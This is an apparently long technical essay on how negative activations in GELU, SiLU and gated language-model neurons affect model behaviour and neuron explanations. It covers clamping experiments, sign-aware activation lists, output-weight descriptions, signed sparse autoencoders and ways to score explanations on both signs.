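In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons mainly damaged grammar, while clamping the many low-distance neurons mainly damaged the other abilities. In Qwen, clamping the Wasserstein neurons did slightly more damage on both kinds of test. The claim that these neurons specialise in grammar is therefore well supported in Llama and Mistral but weakly supported in Qwen.

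Clamping a random 1 per cent of neurons lowered Llama's TSE score by only 0.3 points, so the small negative values of a typical neuron hardly matter on their own. But their effects add up. Clamping a third or half of the neurons in a model raised perplexity considerably, even though these neurons had the most ordinary distributions.

### Telling two tokens apart below zero

Neuron 5176 in an early layer of Pythia-1.4B shows how a neuron can use the negative side of its activation function to separate inputs. Kong and colleagues took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and looked for the pairs, such as "for" and "the", that the neuron separated most given how similar their inputs were. In eight of the top ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative but by different amounts.

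Pythia uses plain GELU neurons, so a pre-activation of −0.75 gives an activation of −0.170 and one of −3 gives −0.004. The neuron subtracts a small multiple of its output weights in the first case and almost nothing in the second. OpenAI's procedure would show both activations to the explainer as 0.

This pattern is common in Pythia-1.4B. Among the neurons with the highest mapping difficulty, at least 30 per cent of the most strongly separated pairs had two negative values in every layer but one. The pattern is rarer in Llama-3.1-8B, where the neurons mostly gave the two tokens opposite signs. Clamping harmed Llama's grammar more in layers with more pairs of negative values. But Kong and colleagues point out that clamping sets both values in such a pair to zero, erasing the difference between them, which may explain part of the correlation.

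They also clamped the same 5 per cent of neurons in Pythia-1.4B at several points during training. The damage to grammar grew as the neurons' distributions moved further from a bell curve, so the model seems to have gradually come to rely on these values. Since Pythia's neurons have no gates, the clamping removes exactly the negative activations.

### What the clamp removes in a gated neuron

Llama, Mistral and Qwen have gated neurons, and there the clamp acts on the gate value. The sign of the activation also depends on the input value, which the clamp leaves alone:

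| Gate value | Input value | Activation | Activation after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | 0 |

The clamp keeps the large negative activations and removes activations of both signs when the gate is closed. The fall from 84.4 to 55.2 per cent is therefore evidence that activations from closed gates matter in some neurons. It doesn't show how much the model depends on negative activations, because most of their strength comes from open gates.

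Clamping negative values to zero also changes a neuron's average output. If a plain GELU neuron has a pre-activation near −0.75 on most tokens, it subtracts about 0.17 times its output weights on those tokens, and later layers were trained with this steady contribution. Removing it could harm the model even if the neuron's negative values never distinguished one token from another. Researchers could separate this effect from the loss of token-specific information by replacing the negative values with their average instead of zero. Kong and colleagues tried four changes to the activation function, but not this one.

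### Does the sign itself matter?

Setting all the positive values of the Wasserstein neurons to zero did more damage than clamping their negative ones, which suggests that the positive side carries most of the information. It also did more damage than the same change to random neurons, so Wasserstein neurons are important on both sides.

In the other experiment, Kong and colleagues used ReLU for positive values and kept SiLU for negative ones. This made very little difference, even though SiLU lies below ReLU by the same amount at x and −x. At a gate value of 1, the change raises the output from 0.731 to 1, and at −1, the clamp raises it from −0.269 to 0. Both are increases of 0.269, but only the clamp did serious damage. This may be because the clamp affects more tokens, since most gates are closed on a typical token. A small change may also matter less when the output is already large.

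Kong and colleagues got their most striking result by reversing the sign of the negative values after SiLU, so that −0.269 became 0.269. Doing this in 2 per cent of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. The reversal doesn't change the size of any value, so they conclude that the sign carries essential information.

But a reversal also moves each value twice as far as setting it to zero. For small changes, the loss typically grows with the square of the change, so the reversal could raise the loss four times as much even if the sign didn't matter. The increase in perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277 corresponds to a rise in loss of 5.9. Clamping 2 per cent of the Wasserstein neurons doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, which corresponds to a rise of 0.7, about an eighth as much. The excess over four times may not be due to the sign, because the square rule breaks down for large changes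 and errors in early layers can grow in later ones. A fairer test would keep the sign and move each value as far as the reversal does in the opposite direction, for example from −0.269 to −0.807.

### A closed gate that promotes "again"

OLMo-7B neuron 31.9634, the "again" neuron, can promote its word even when its gate is closed. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found that when "again" is already plausible, the neuron's gate and input values are both negative, and the resulting positive activation makes the word more likely.

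In a gated neuron, a small negative value after SiLU can still lead to a fairly large activation. For example, if the gate value is −1 and the input value is −5, the activation is 1.34, whereas with a ReLU gate it would be zero. The largest activation of this kind, with both values negative, was 1.58 in 20 million tokens. Since SiLU never goes below −0.278, the input value must have been at least 5.7 in size.

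The dip in SiLU also limits the effect when "again" is already very likely. As a simplified example, let the gate and input values both be −a, where a measures how strongly the stream points towards "again":

| a | SiLU(−a) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.269 | 0.27 |
| 2.2 | −0.220 | 0.48 |
| 4 | −0.072 | 0.29 |
| 6 | −0.015 | 0.09 |

The neuron would help most when "again" is a moderately strong candidate. This fits the texts Gerstner and Schütze found, in which "again" already ranked high but the model might still have output another word.

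Both values are negative on about 3.5 million of the 20 million tokens. "Again" can't be a plausible next word on most of these, so the pattern applies to the strongest activations of this kind, not all of them.

This role doesn't show up in an ordinary list of the neuron's most extreme activations. The highest activation is 3.48, with both values positive. The top two examples are "door" before "often" and the end of "volcanoes" before "body", which have no obvious connection with "again". The lowest activation is −5.12, with an open gate and a negative input value. The activations involved in this role reach at most 1.58, so they appear at neither end, and adding the most negative examples wouldn't help. Gerstner and Schütze found the role because they sorted the activations within each sign combination.

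In their 2025 paper, which uses the opposite signs for this neuron, the same role appears as a negative activation:

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights | Against "again" | Towards "again" |
| Gate value when "again" is plausible | Slightly negative | Slightly negative |
| Input value when "again" is plausible | Positive | Negative |
| Activation when "again" is plausible | Negative | Positive |
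| Effect on "again" in this case | Raises its score | Raises its score |
| Strongest activation before words like "instead" | 5.12 | −5.12 |

Only the signs of the input and output weights are reversed, so the neuron does the same thing in both papers. In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze measured a cosine of −0.72 between its gate and input weights, which becomes 0.72 after the reversal. Someone who read only one of the papers might therefore take the neuron as an example of a useful negative activation (from the 2025 paper) or a useful positive one (from the 2026 paper). The gate is slightly closed in both.

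Gerstner and Schütze present this neuron as a counterexample to the common assumption that GELU and SiLU work essentially like ReLU. Their evidence comes from the neuron's weights and the texts on which it activates. They didn't clamp the gate value to see how much the score of "again" would fall, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Models that continue training without negative values

To speed up language models, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting and Low-parameter gating*, removed the negative values of SiLU from every neuron in a model. If a gate gives exactly zero, the computer can skip the rest of that neuron's calculation. Their function, R-S+, is zero for negative gate values and equal to SiLU for positive ones. Kong and colleagues made the same change in 1 per cent of neurons, but here the model could adapt to it through further training.

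They trained a model with 0.81 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens, switched the function, and continued for about 80 billion more. A comparison model had the same additional training with SiLU. The final losses on held-out text were:

| Function after the switch | Negative gate values | Positive gate values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | SiLU | 2.145 |
| R-S+ | Zero | SiLU | 2.153 |
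| ReLU | Zero | Unchanged | 2.159 |

Without negative values, the loss was 0.36 per cent higher, which raises perplexity by about 0.8 per cent. Clamping 2 per cent of the Wasserstein neurons in a trained Llama model doubled its perplexity. The models and texts differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

The remaining increase in loss, 0.008, is small but probably real, since repeated training runs of a model of this size differed by about 0.002. In another design, where the gate has fewer parameters, the model with R-S+ had a slightly lower loss than the one with SiLU (2.148 compared with 2.150), but that difference could easily be chance.

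Lomeli and colleagues also measured how long recovery takes. Models of various sizes needed at most 25 additional training tokens per parameter to get back to their pre-switch loss. The comparison models kept improving during this time, so the switched models were still behind them at that point.

Recovery was less complete in some other models. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, didn't return to its earlier loss after 80 tokens per parameter, though a version that kept SiLU did. Qwen3-1.7B's loss rose from 1.843 to 1.875. In that experiment, training also included a penalty that pushed the share of zeros to 90 per cent, so the model lost many small positive values too.

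Other experiments with ReLU also found small differences. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports on several networks trained with GELU, then fine-tuned with ReLU for one pass through the data. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, and in one image classifier only from 70.30 to 70.15 per cent. About 70 per cent of that classifier's pre-activations were negative before the switch. The proposed explanation is that training had pushed many of them so low that GELU's output was already close to zero, so replacing it with zero changed little.

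*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares language models trained from the start with ReLU or SiLU. Their final losses were about equal, and the SiLU models did slightly better on test tasks. In Shazeer's 2020 experiments, models with gated SiLU or GELU layers also did only slightly better than the one with gated ReLU layers.

These small advantages may come from easier training. A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is negative on every token gets no gradient and can stop learning permanently, but a SiLU neuron still gets one. *Stochastic activations* (2025), an earlier paper from the group at Meta, therefore describes training with SiLU first and switching to ReLU later, which makes training easier and still produces exact zeros. If easier training is SiLU's main advantage, its negative values could be useful during training but unnecessary in the finished model.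 This is compatible with the results of Kong and colleagues, because a network trained with these values throughout may well come to rely on them.

### Dropping small activations without retraining

Research on activation sparsity tests a finished model more directly, by looking for activations that a computer can skip without retraining the model. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 70 per cent of activations with the smallest magnitudes in each MLP layer, choosing them separately for every token. Perplexity rose by less than 3 per cent in most of the ten gated-neuron models they tested.

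The activations they examined roughly followed a Laplace distribution centred on zero, which has a sharp peak and long tails. If they followed it exactly, the 70 per cent of activations closest to zero would account for only 12 per cent of the total squared activation.

This need not conflict with the damage from clamping 1 per cent of neurons, because the two methods remove different things. Liu and colleagues ranked activations by absolute value, so they kept a closed gate's contribution whenever a large input value made it big enough. They would probably have kept the "again" neuron's activation of 1.58. Kong and colleagues removed all of the chosen neurons' closed-gate contributions, including the largest. Most closed gates may contribute almost nothing, while a few contribute a lot.

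The perplexity results also don't rule out damage to particular abilities. In the experiments by Kong and colleagues, two versions of Llama with about the same perplexity scored 55.2 and 85.9 per cent on TSE, a grammar test. When perplexity rises only slightly, such a large drop in grammar scores is less likely, but only a grammar test could rule it out.

The share of activations that researchers can remove from a model also depends on how they choose which to remove and how much loss of quality they accept. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps the largest activations until they make up a chosen share of the total magnitude. Lomeli and colleagues cite this method as removing at most 40 per cent of activations in an 8-billion-parameter model if quality may fall by only 1 per cent.

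### Using a value and needing it

Kong and colleagues tested whether a trained model uses the small negative values by changing them while keeping all the weights fixed. Lomeli and colleagues tested whether a model needs them by training without them and measuring how good the result was. A model can use these values heavily without needing them, because training without them would find another way to do the same job.

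This can be true even of large positive gate values. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained small language models with a gate function that peaks at a gate value of about 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. They compared these models with ordinary SwiGLU models trained on the same data:

| Model size | Loss with SiLU gate | Loss with the falling gate | Increase in loss when large positive gate values are removed from the trained SiLU model |
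|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 5.727 | 5.720 | 0.40 |
| 30 million parameters | 3.554 | 3.558 | 0.96 |

The trained SwiGLU models depended on their large positive gate values, but models trained without them did about equally well. These models are tiny, so the result may not hold for larger ones. It also doesn't justify leaving large positive gate values out of an explanation of a SwiGLU model.

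A neuron explanation describes a particular trained model, so small negative values matter only if that model uses them. Evidence from clamping suggests that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B do, in a small share of their neurons. Leaving out the texts on which a neuron's gate is closed probably loses little for a typical neuron, but it could hide a Wasserstein neuron's role in grammar.

Switching to R-S+ and retraining the model might avoid the problem, because a neuron would then write exactly zero whenever its gate is closed, leaving only two of the four sign combinations to explain. But retraining may move a function such as subject-verb agreement to other neurons, so explanations of the retrained model wouldn't necessarily apply to the original. Neurons with open gates would also still produce large negative activations, which a list of top-activating examples would omit.

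## Ways of describing a neuron on both signs

A gated neuron's largest negative activations are as easy to record as its largest positive ones, because a single run of the model over a sample of text produces both. It is harder to decide how to sort the texts and how to describe the neuron's effect on the output in each group. Researchers have sorted texts by the sign of the activation and by the signs of the gate and input values. They have also based descriptions on the output weights, and replaced neurons with features that are never negative.

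### One list for each sign

Choi and colleagues took sequences of at most 95 tokens from a million chat conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web pages. For every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they made one list of the sequences with the highest activation on any token and another of those with the lowest. A sequence can be in both lists if the neuron's activation is strongly positive on one token and strongly negative on another.

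From then on, they treated the two sides of each neuron as separate neurons. The explainer, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, described one side at a time, using 10 to 20 sequences from that side. They kept the best of 25 descriptions per side, which left 917,504 out of about 23 million.

GPT-4o mini cost $15,951, and the scoring took 2,891 GPU hours, which cost $5,174. That comes to 4.6 cents per neuron, or 2.3 cents per side, excluding the cost of running Llama over the texts. A human expert who described one side of each of 100 neurons needed about 3.6 minutes per side. At that speed, describing the whole model by hand would take about 55,000 hours.

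Reversing the signs of a neuron's input and output weights swaps its two lists but doesn't change their contents. The pair of descriptions therefore stays the same, but a description from only one list depends on an arbitrary choice of sign.

The two lists cover only the extremes, and Choi and colleagues left lower ranges to future work. Each list can also mix two sign combinations, since a positive activation can be the product of two positive values or two negative ones. A label such as "none of" for a neuron's negative side describes when the neuron is strongly negative, but not which tokens it then makes more likely.

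Newer explainers don't necessarily include the negative list. NeuronScope, which Liu and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, describes each neuron by the texts on which its activation is high. All three models have gated neurons, so NeuronScope divides the positive side into several concepts and assigns none to the negative side. In layer 10 of Llama, it found an average of 5.5 concepts per neuron. By sign symmetry, the negative side should have about as many, so the total may be closer to 11.

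NeuronScope's steps for splitting and revising descriptions don't depend on the activation's sign, so they would also work on activations multiplied by −1. Describing both signs would take about twice the compute.

### One list for each sign combination

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to separate the sign combinations. It records how often each combination occurs, and the average and most extreme values of four numbers within it: the gate value, the gate value after SiLU, the input value and the activation. The texts with the most extreme values are kept in 16 lists, one for each number in each combination, with 16 texts per list. A text can appear only once per list, even if several of its tokens have extreme values, so one repetitive document can't fill it.

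The separate lists for the gate and input values help show what each set of reading weights detects. Texts with the largest activations usually satisfy both the gate's condition and the input's, which makes the two conditions hard to tell apart. In the "when" neuron, for example, the gate responds to the absence of "when" and the input value to time-related words. A list sorted by gate value can include texts that satisfy only the gate's condition.

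The frequencies show how typical a list is. If a combination accounts for 1 per cent of tokens, its 16 texts may be striking but poor evidence of what the neuron usually does.

Running OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens and recording these values took about five days on one A100 GPU. Generating a web page for one neuron then takes 30 to 60 seconds, without running the model again. Pages for all 352,256 neurons would take four to eight months on one machine, so the website shows only a selection, and users can generate others themselves.

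GLUScope leaves the interpretation to the reader. Automatically describing the activation lists for all four combinations would cost about 9 cents per neuron, or $32,000 for OLMo-7B, at the price Choi and colleagues paid per list. Many of these descriptions would be of little use, because activations with a closed gate are often close to zero. Researchers could save money by describing a combination only if its largest activation is, say, at least a fifth of the neuron's largest in absolute value. This rule would keep the combination in which the "again" neuron promotes its word, where the largest activation is 1.58, compared with 5.12 in absolute value for the neuron overall.

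A sample of 20 million tokens is small for finding rare behaviour. A context that occurs once in 100 million tokens has only about an 18 per cent chance of appearing in it. GLUScope also shows only the extremes within each combination, and Gerstner and Schütze have not yet added information about the output weights to its pages. GLUScope can't be used directly on mixture-of-experts models.

### Descriptions from the output weights

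Lists of texts show when a neuron is active. To describe what it then does, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two methods that don't require searching for texts. The simpler one, VocabProj, compares the output weights with the vocabulary:

token scores = U × norm(output weights)

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies to the residual stream before its final step, and U is the matrix that converts the stream into a score for each token. An explainer writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

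The other method, TokenChange, fixes the activation at a high value while the model runs on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each. It then averages the change in every token's score and gives the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes what later layers do with the neuron's output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated that, for all MLP features in Gemma-2 2B, collecting top-activating examples from 25,000 passages takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and about 390 times as much as TokenChange.

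The researchers tested the descriptions on 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model wrote five sentences that fitted each description and five unrelated ones, and a description passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron more on average than the unrelated ones. Descriptions from top-activating examples passed for 86 per cent of neurons, compared with 71 per cent for VocabProj and 74 per cent for TokenChange. The output-based descriptions worked better for identifying text that the model had written while the researchers changed the neuron's activation.

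#### Reading the ranking for a negative activation

The VocabProj ranking shows the effect of a positive activation. A negative activation reverses that effect, so it raises the scores of tokens with negative dot products and lowers those of tokens with positive ones. Suppose a neuron's output weights have a dot product of 0.06 with "where" and −0.10 with "when". At an activation of 3, the neuron raises the score of "where" by 0.18 and lowers that of "when" by 0.30. At an activation of −5, it lowers "where" by 0.30 and raises "when" by 0.50.

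In Llama models, reversing the ranking is exact, because norm(−v) = −norm(v). GPT-2's version of the rescaling also adds a constant vector β, which gives:

norm(−v) = −norm(v) + 2β

The constant favours the same tokens whichever way the output weights point, so it should be left out before the ranking is read in reverse. For TokenChange, a reversed ranking is only a guess, because later layers may not respond to opposite changes in opposite ways. Describing the negative side requires a separate run, with the activation fixed at a negative value that the neuron actually reaches.

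Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't distinguish between promoted and suppressed concepts, which they list as a simplification. Their prompt for VocabProj presents the tokens only as related to the vector. An explainer that sees "when" among the "when" neuron's tokens could therefore conclude that the neuron promotes it. That would be wrong for the top-activating examples, where the neuron makes "when" less likely.

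Their test with changed activations could miss such an error. They fixed each neuron at two positive and two negative values and had a language model judge the resulting texts as one set. A description meant for positive activations could therefore pass because its concept appeared in texts generated at negative ones.

#### Combining texts and output tokens

The output weights don't show which texts activate a neuron, or whether its activation is ever strongly negative. A complete description therefore needs both the output weights and the neuron's activations on text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder feature that activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. A reader would need both facts to think of phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

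They compared the two kinds of description for 100 such features, using only descriptions that had passed their tests. The two were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent they covered different but complementary aspects of the feature, and for another 23 per cent the output-based description was more general. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear connection. Knowing which texts activate a feature is therefore often not enough to guess its effect on the output.

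For a gated neuron, the texts with the most positive activations should be paired with the ranking as it stands, and those with the most negative activations with the reversed ranking. The combined prompt used by Gur-Arieh and colleagues allows only the first pairing, because it shows activations on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 10. With both pairings, a description of the "when" neuron could read "If 'when' is absent, makes it more likely after time-related words and less likely elsewhere." This stays correct if someone reverses the neuron's signs, because it describes the neuron's effects and not the sign of its activation.

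Output tokens can also help find texts that activate a neuron's rarely active side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the output tokens and descriptions of features that had never activated on a large sample. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features that read the residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those that read an MLP layer's output. They didn't test this method on the negative sides of neurons.

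VocabProj works less well in early layers, whose output passes through many more layers before it reaches the vocabulary. It is also of little use for describing entropy neurons or neurons that mainly act on later neurons. In such cases, a description has to include the affected component, such as an attention head, and whether the neuron strengthens or weakens it when the activation is positive and when it is negative.

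### Features that are never negative

Sparse autoencoders avoid negative activations by replacing the neurons with a larger set of features. In their usual form, they compute:

features = ReLU(W × x + b)
reconstruction = D × features + b′

The vector x holds activations from the model, such as those of all neurons in an MLP layer. The encoder weights W and the constant b determine how active each feature is, and D contains one output direction per feature. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to x while keeping few features active at once. Related models called transcoders predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Anthropic's researchers use transcoder features in place of neurons to trace how a model reaches an answer.

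The encoder still takes signed activations as input. Suppose a feature has a weight of −0.5 for one neuron and 0.2 for another, with b = −1. If the neurons' activations are −5.28 and 0.3, the feature's value is 2.64 + 0.06 − 1 = 1.70. If the first activation is 5.28 instead, the sum is −3.58 and the feature is zero. The feature's top-activating examples can therefore be texts on which a neuron is strongly negative, so the standard procedure can describe those texts.

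This works well if a neuron's two sides are unrelated. The Llama neuron with "Times" on one side and words that introduce lists on the other could contribute to two separate features, each with its own description. If the sides are opposites, the split hides the connection between them. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that a feature restricted to values of zero or more can't represent both ends of a contrast such as male and female. To represent both, the autoencoder needs one feature with the direction d and another with the direction −d. Readers can't tell from the two descriptions that the features are opposites, although they could by comparing the directions.

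Each layer needs its own features, which have to be trained and described. Zhu and colleagues trained each autoencoder on about 120 million token vectors and gave it 16 times as many features as the residual stream has entries, or 40,960 features for one layer of Qwen3-4B. The reconstruction is also incomplete. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tested a standard autoencoder for a layer of Pythia-160M and found that it left out about 17 per cent of the squared length of the model's vectors. Descriptions of its features don't cover that remainder.

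### Features with a sign

Zhu and colleagues proposed an autoencoder whose features can be negative. It is based on TopK, a common design that keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Their version, AbsTopK, keeps the k values that are largest in size, whatever their sign. With k = 2:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 4 | −3.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
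| After TopK | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After AbsTopK | 4 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The rule follows from minimising the squared difference between the values before and after selection. Keeping a value u reduces this difference by u², so it is best to keep the values with the largest squares. In the example, AbsTopK leaves a squared difference of 1.25, while TopK leaves 12.5. TopK is best only if negative values aren't allowed.

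Zhu and colleagues showed what such a feature can represent by using pairs of sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman". One feature was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". They also compared AbsTopK with TopK in eight layers from four language models. On six tests of how well features capture or control concepts, AbsTopK scored higher in 41 of 48 comparisons, and its reconstructions were usually more accurate.

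Nelson and colleagues later got mixed results. They trained each type more than once on activations from Pythia-160M, with different random starting points:

| | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| Overlap between the features active in two training runs | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Removing a misleading cue (higher is better) | 0.381 | 0.330 |

AbsTopK reconstructed the activations less accurately, which Nelson and colleagues think may be due to differences in training. But its features were much more consistent between runs. Consistency matters for explanations because if a feature disappears when someone retrains the autoencoder, its description may reflect the autoencoder more than the language model.

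The last row comes from a test in which researchers set features to zero to remove an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions. Nelson and colleagues suggest that setting features to zero may favour TopK, where zero clearly means a concept is absent. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because Zhu and colleagues also set features to zero in this test, and AbsTopK did better in all eight layers. The two groups used different models, and Zhu and colleagues allowed about twice as many active features relative to the size of the residual stream.

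Neither result shows that features that can take either sign are easier to describe. Zhu and colleagues left out automatic descriptions because they considered the available test unreliable, and "man" and "woman" are a single example. AbsTopK may reduce the number of features, but it doesn't reduce the number of descriptions, because each feature still requires two lists of texts, one for each sign.

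### Inhibited features read zero

Restricting features to values of zero or more can hide inhibition. Suppose the context contributes 4 to a feature's value before ReLU, and another feature contributes −6. The sum is −2, so the feature's recorded value is zero. It would also be zero on an unrelated text, so the recorded value doesn't show that the feature would have been active without the inhibition.

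The graphs in Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing have nodes only for the features active on a particular prompt. A feature inhibited to zero contributes nothing to later features, so it has no node. If the model gives an answer because one feature switched off another that would have prevented that answer, the graph can show the first feature but not the second.

An appendix in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a related difficulty with connections between features. The researchers sampled 1,000 features and checked which pairs of connected features were ever active together on about 150 million tokens. They treated the other connections as unused. But they note that a strong negative connection may keep the second feature from becoming active, in which case complete inhibition would look the same as no connection.

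Weaker inhibition can still appear in the graph. If the negative contribution in the example were −1, the feature's activation would be 3, and the graph could include a negative connection to it. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every connection, so inhibition counts as much as support of the same size. Readers still have to check the sign of each connection.

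Suppressing a feature in experiments doesn't solve the problem either. According to the same appendix in the Transformer Circuits Thread, setting a feature to zero often changed the answer too little, so the researchers had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that such experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely, even when the features play the roles that the graph suggests. A negative multiple removes the feature and also adds the opposite of its output direction, which the feature never does on its own.

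Researchers can find an inhibited feature by looking at its value before ReLU and recalculating it without the suspected inhibitor. In the example, the value would rise from −2 to 4. They can also compare the prompt with a similar one on which the feature is active. AbsTopK wouldn't be enough, because it keeps only the k values largest in magnitude and may drop a small negative one. If it keeps a negative value, the vector contains the opposite direction, whether or not anything inhibited the feature.

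### Plain and gated neurons

The best method depends mainly on which activations a neuron can have:

| Type of neuron | Texts to collect | Effect on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Highest activations | Read the ranking as it stands |
| Plain GELU | Highest activations, and for a few neurons two ranges of negative pre-activations | Read it as it stands, because negative activations have only small effects |
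| Gated, with ReLU | Highest and lowest activations | Reverse the ranking for negative activations |
| SwiGLU or GEGLU | Highest and lowest activations, and all four sign combinations if closed gates have large effects | Reverse the ranking for negative activations |

A list of a plain GELU neuron's lowest activations is of little use, because many tokens nearly tie at −0.17. For the neurons whose small negative values Kong and colleagues found to matter, researchers could instead collect one list of tokens with pre-activations near −0.75, where the neuron subtracts the most, and another of tokens below −3, where it writes almost nothing. An explainer could then describe what distinguishes the two lists. Perhaps 1 per cent of neurons are of this kind, so researchers could first clamp each neuron's negative values and collect the lists only for neurons where this noticeably changes the model's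 predictions.

For gated neurons, the list of lowest activations should be standard. It costs about 2 cents more per neuron, and for about half of all neurons it contains the stronger side. The four lists are most useful for neurons that matter for a particular answer while their gate is closed. Sparse autoencoders are better for finding a concept anywhere in a layer, but they don't replace neuron descriptions for learning what a particular neuron does, since one neuron can contribute to many features with either sign.

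## Scoring an explanation on both signs

Suppose a gated neuron's activations are 8 and 6 on two words about the US East Coast, −7 on each of two words about the West Coast, and zero on six unrelated words. This example is a simplified version of the "West/East coast" neuron that Choi and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A simulator given the description "East coast" predicts 7 on the first two tokens and 0 on the rest. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the activations when the negative ones are clamped to zero, but only 0.79 with the true activations. The two West Coast words, which the description leaves out, account for 98 of the 198 (49 per cent) in the sum of squared activations.

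| Description | Predictions | Correlation with clamped activations | Correlation with signed activations | Correlation with absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "East coast" | 7, 7, then zeros | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| "Coast words" | 7 on all four coast words | 0.60 | 0 | 0.99 |
| "East coast positive, West coast negative" | 7, 7, six zeros, −7, −7 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0 |

With clamped activations, the description that covers half of what the neuron does scores highest. With absolute values, the highest score goes to "coast words", which doesn't tell a reader when the neuron adds its output weights and when it subtracts them. The full description scores highest only with signed activations. OpenAI's code uses signed activations, but it would still score "East coast" at 0.79, which doesn't show that the description leaves out half of the neuron's activity.

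### Four ways to compute a score

The simplest remedy is to let the simulator predict negative numbers. The signed score is then the ordinary simulation score with predictions from −10 to 10:

signed score = correlation of ŝ and a

Here ŝ is the signed prediction and a is the signed activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this scale in *ADAG* for a neuron group's effect on the output. They calculated how much each group contributed to the scores of candidate next tokens and divided by the largest absolute value. One language model described the pattern, and another predicted the contributions from the description alone. For eight groups involved in the question about Dallas and its state capital, a language model's descriptions averaged 0.81 and a human expert's averaged 0.65. Language models can therefore make useful signed predictions, but apparently nobody has tried the scale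 on activations.

A signed score doesn't show which half of a description is wrong. For that, each side needs its own score:

positive score = correlation of p⁺ and max(a, 0)
negative score = correlation of p⁻ and max(−a, 0)

The predictions p⁺ and p⁻ come from the descriptions of the positive and negative sides and are never negative. In the example, "East coast" has a positive score of 0.99 and "West coast" has a negative score of 1.00.

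An explanation can be scored in the same way on each of the four sign combinations of a gated neuron's gate and input values. The target for a combination is the size of the activation on tokens where that combination occurs, and zero on all others. If the gate is open on every coast word, these scores equal the scores for the positive and negative sides. They would differ for the OLMo "again" neuron, whose largest positive activations come from a combination without a clear pattern. A single score for the positive side would mostly reflect those activations, rather than the smaller, explainable ones that occur when the gate and input values are both negative.

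To get one number from two side scores, researchers could weight each by its share of the squared activation:

weighted score = e⁺ × positive score + e⁻ × negative score
e⁻ = Σ max(−a, 0)² / Σ a², and e⁺ = 1 − e⁻

The neuron's output weights are the same on every token, so e⁻ is also the negative side's share of the total squared length of the vectors the neuron writes to the residual stream. Ge and colleagues used a similar ratio to measure how much of a gated layer's activity comes from large positive gate values. For OLMo-7B neuron 29.4180, whose extremes are 14.41 and −2.31, e⁻ would be only 2.5 per cent if computed from one token at each extreme.

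| Score | "East coast" only | "Coast words" for both sides | "East coast" and "West coast" | Tried on neuron explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.79 | 0 | 0.99 | For output effects, not activations |
| Positive, negative | 0.99, none | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.99, 1.00 | Yes, but with separate texts for each side |
| Each sign combination | As above if all gates are open | As above | As above | No |
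| Weighted, counting a missing description as 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 | No |

Squared activation can be a poor measure of importance, because later layers may respond more to one side than to the other. One could instead weight each side by how much clamping it changes the model's predictions. For example, the negative side of neuron 21.10677 would get 95 per cent of the weight, based on each side's average contribution on the addition prompts studied by Arora and colleagues. This weighting is also untested, and it depends on the prompts.

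### Why separate scores don't test a pair of descriptions

Choi and colleagues scored each description on the texts with the strongest activations of its own sign, plus a few random texts. The test for a positive description therefore includes the texts with the strongest negative activations only by chance.

Suppose both sides of the coast neuron get the description "coast words". The positive description scores 0.99 on the eight tokens without the West Coast words, and the negative one scores 1.00 on the eight without the East Coast words. Both scores are high, but a reader can't tell from the descriptions which sign the neuron will have on "Puget Sound". Scoring each description on all ten tokens lowers the scores to 0.60 and 0.61, because each description now predicts activity on two words where its side is inactive.

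A joint test turns the two predictions into one signed number:

ŝ = (M⁺ × p⁺ − M⁻ × p⁻) / 10

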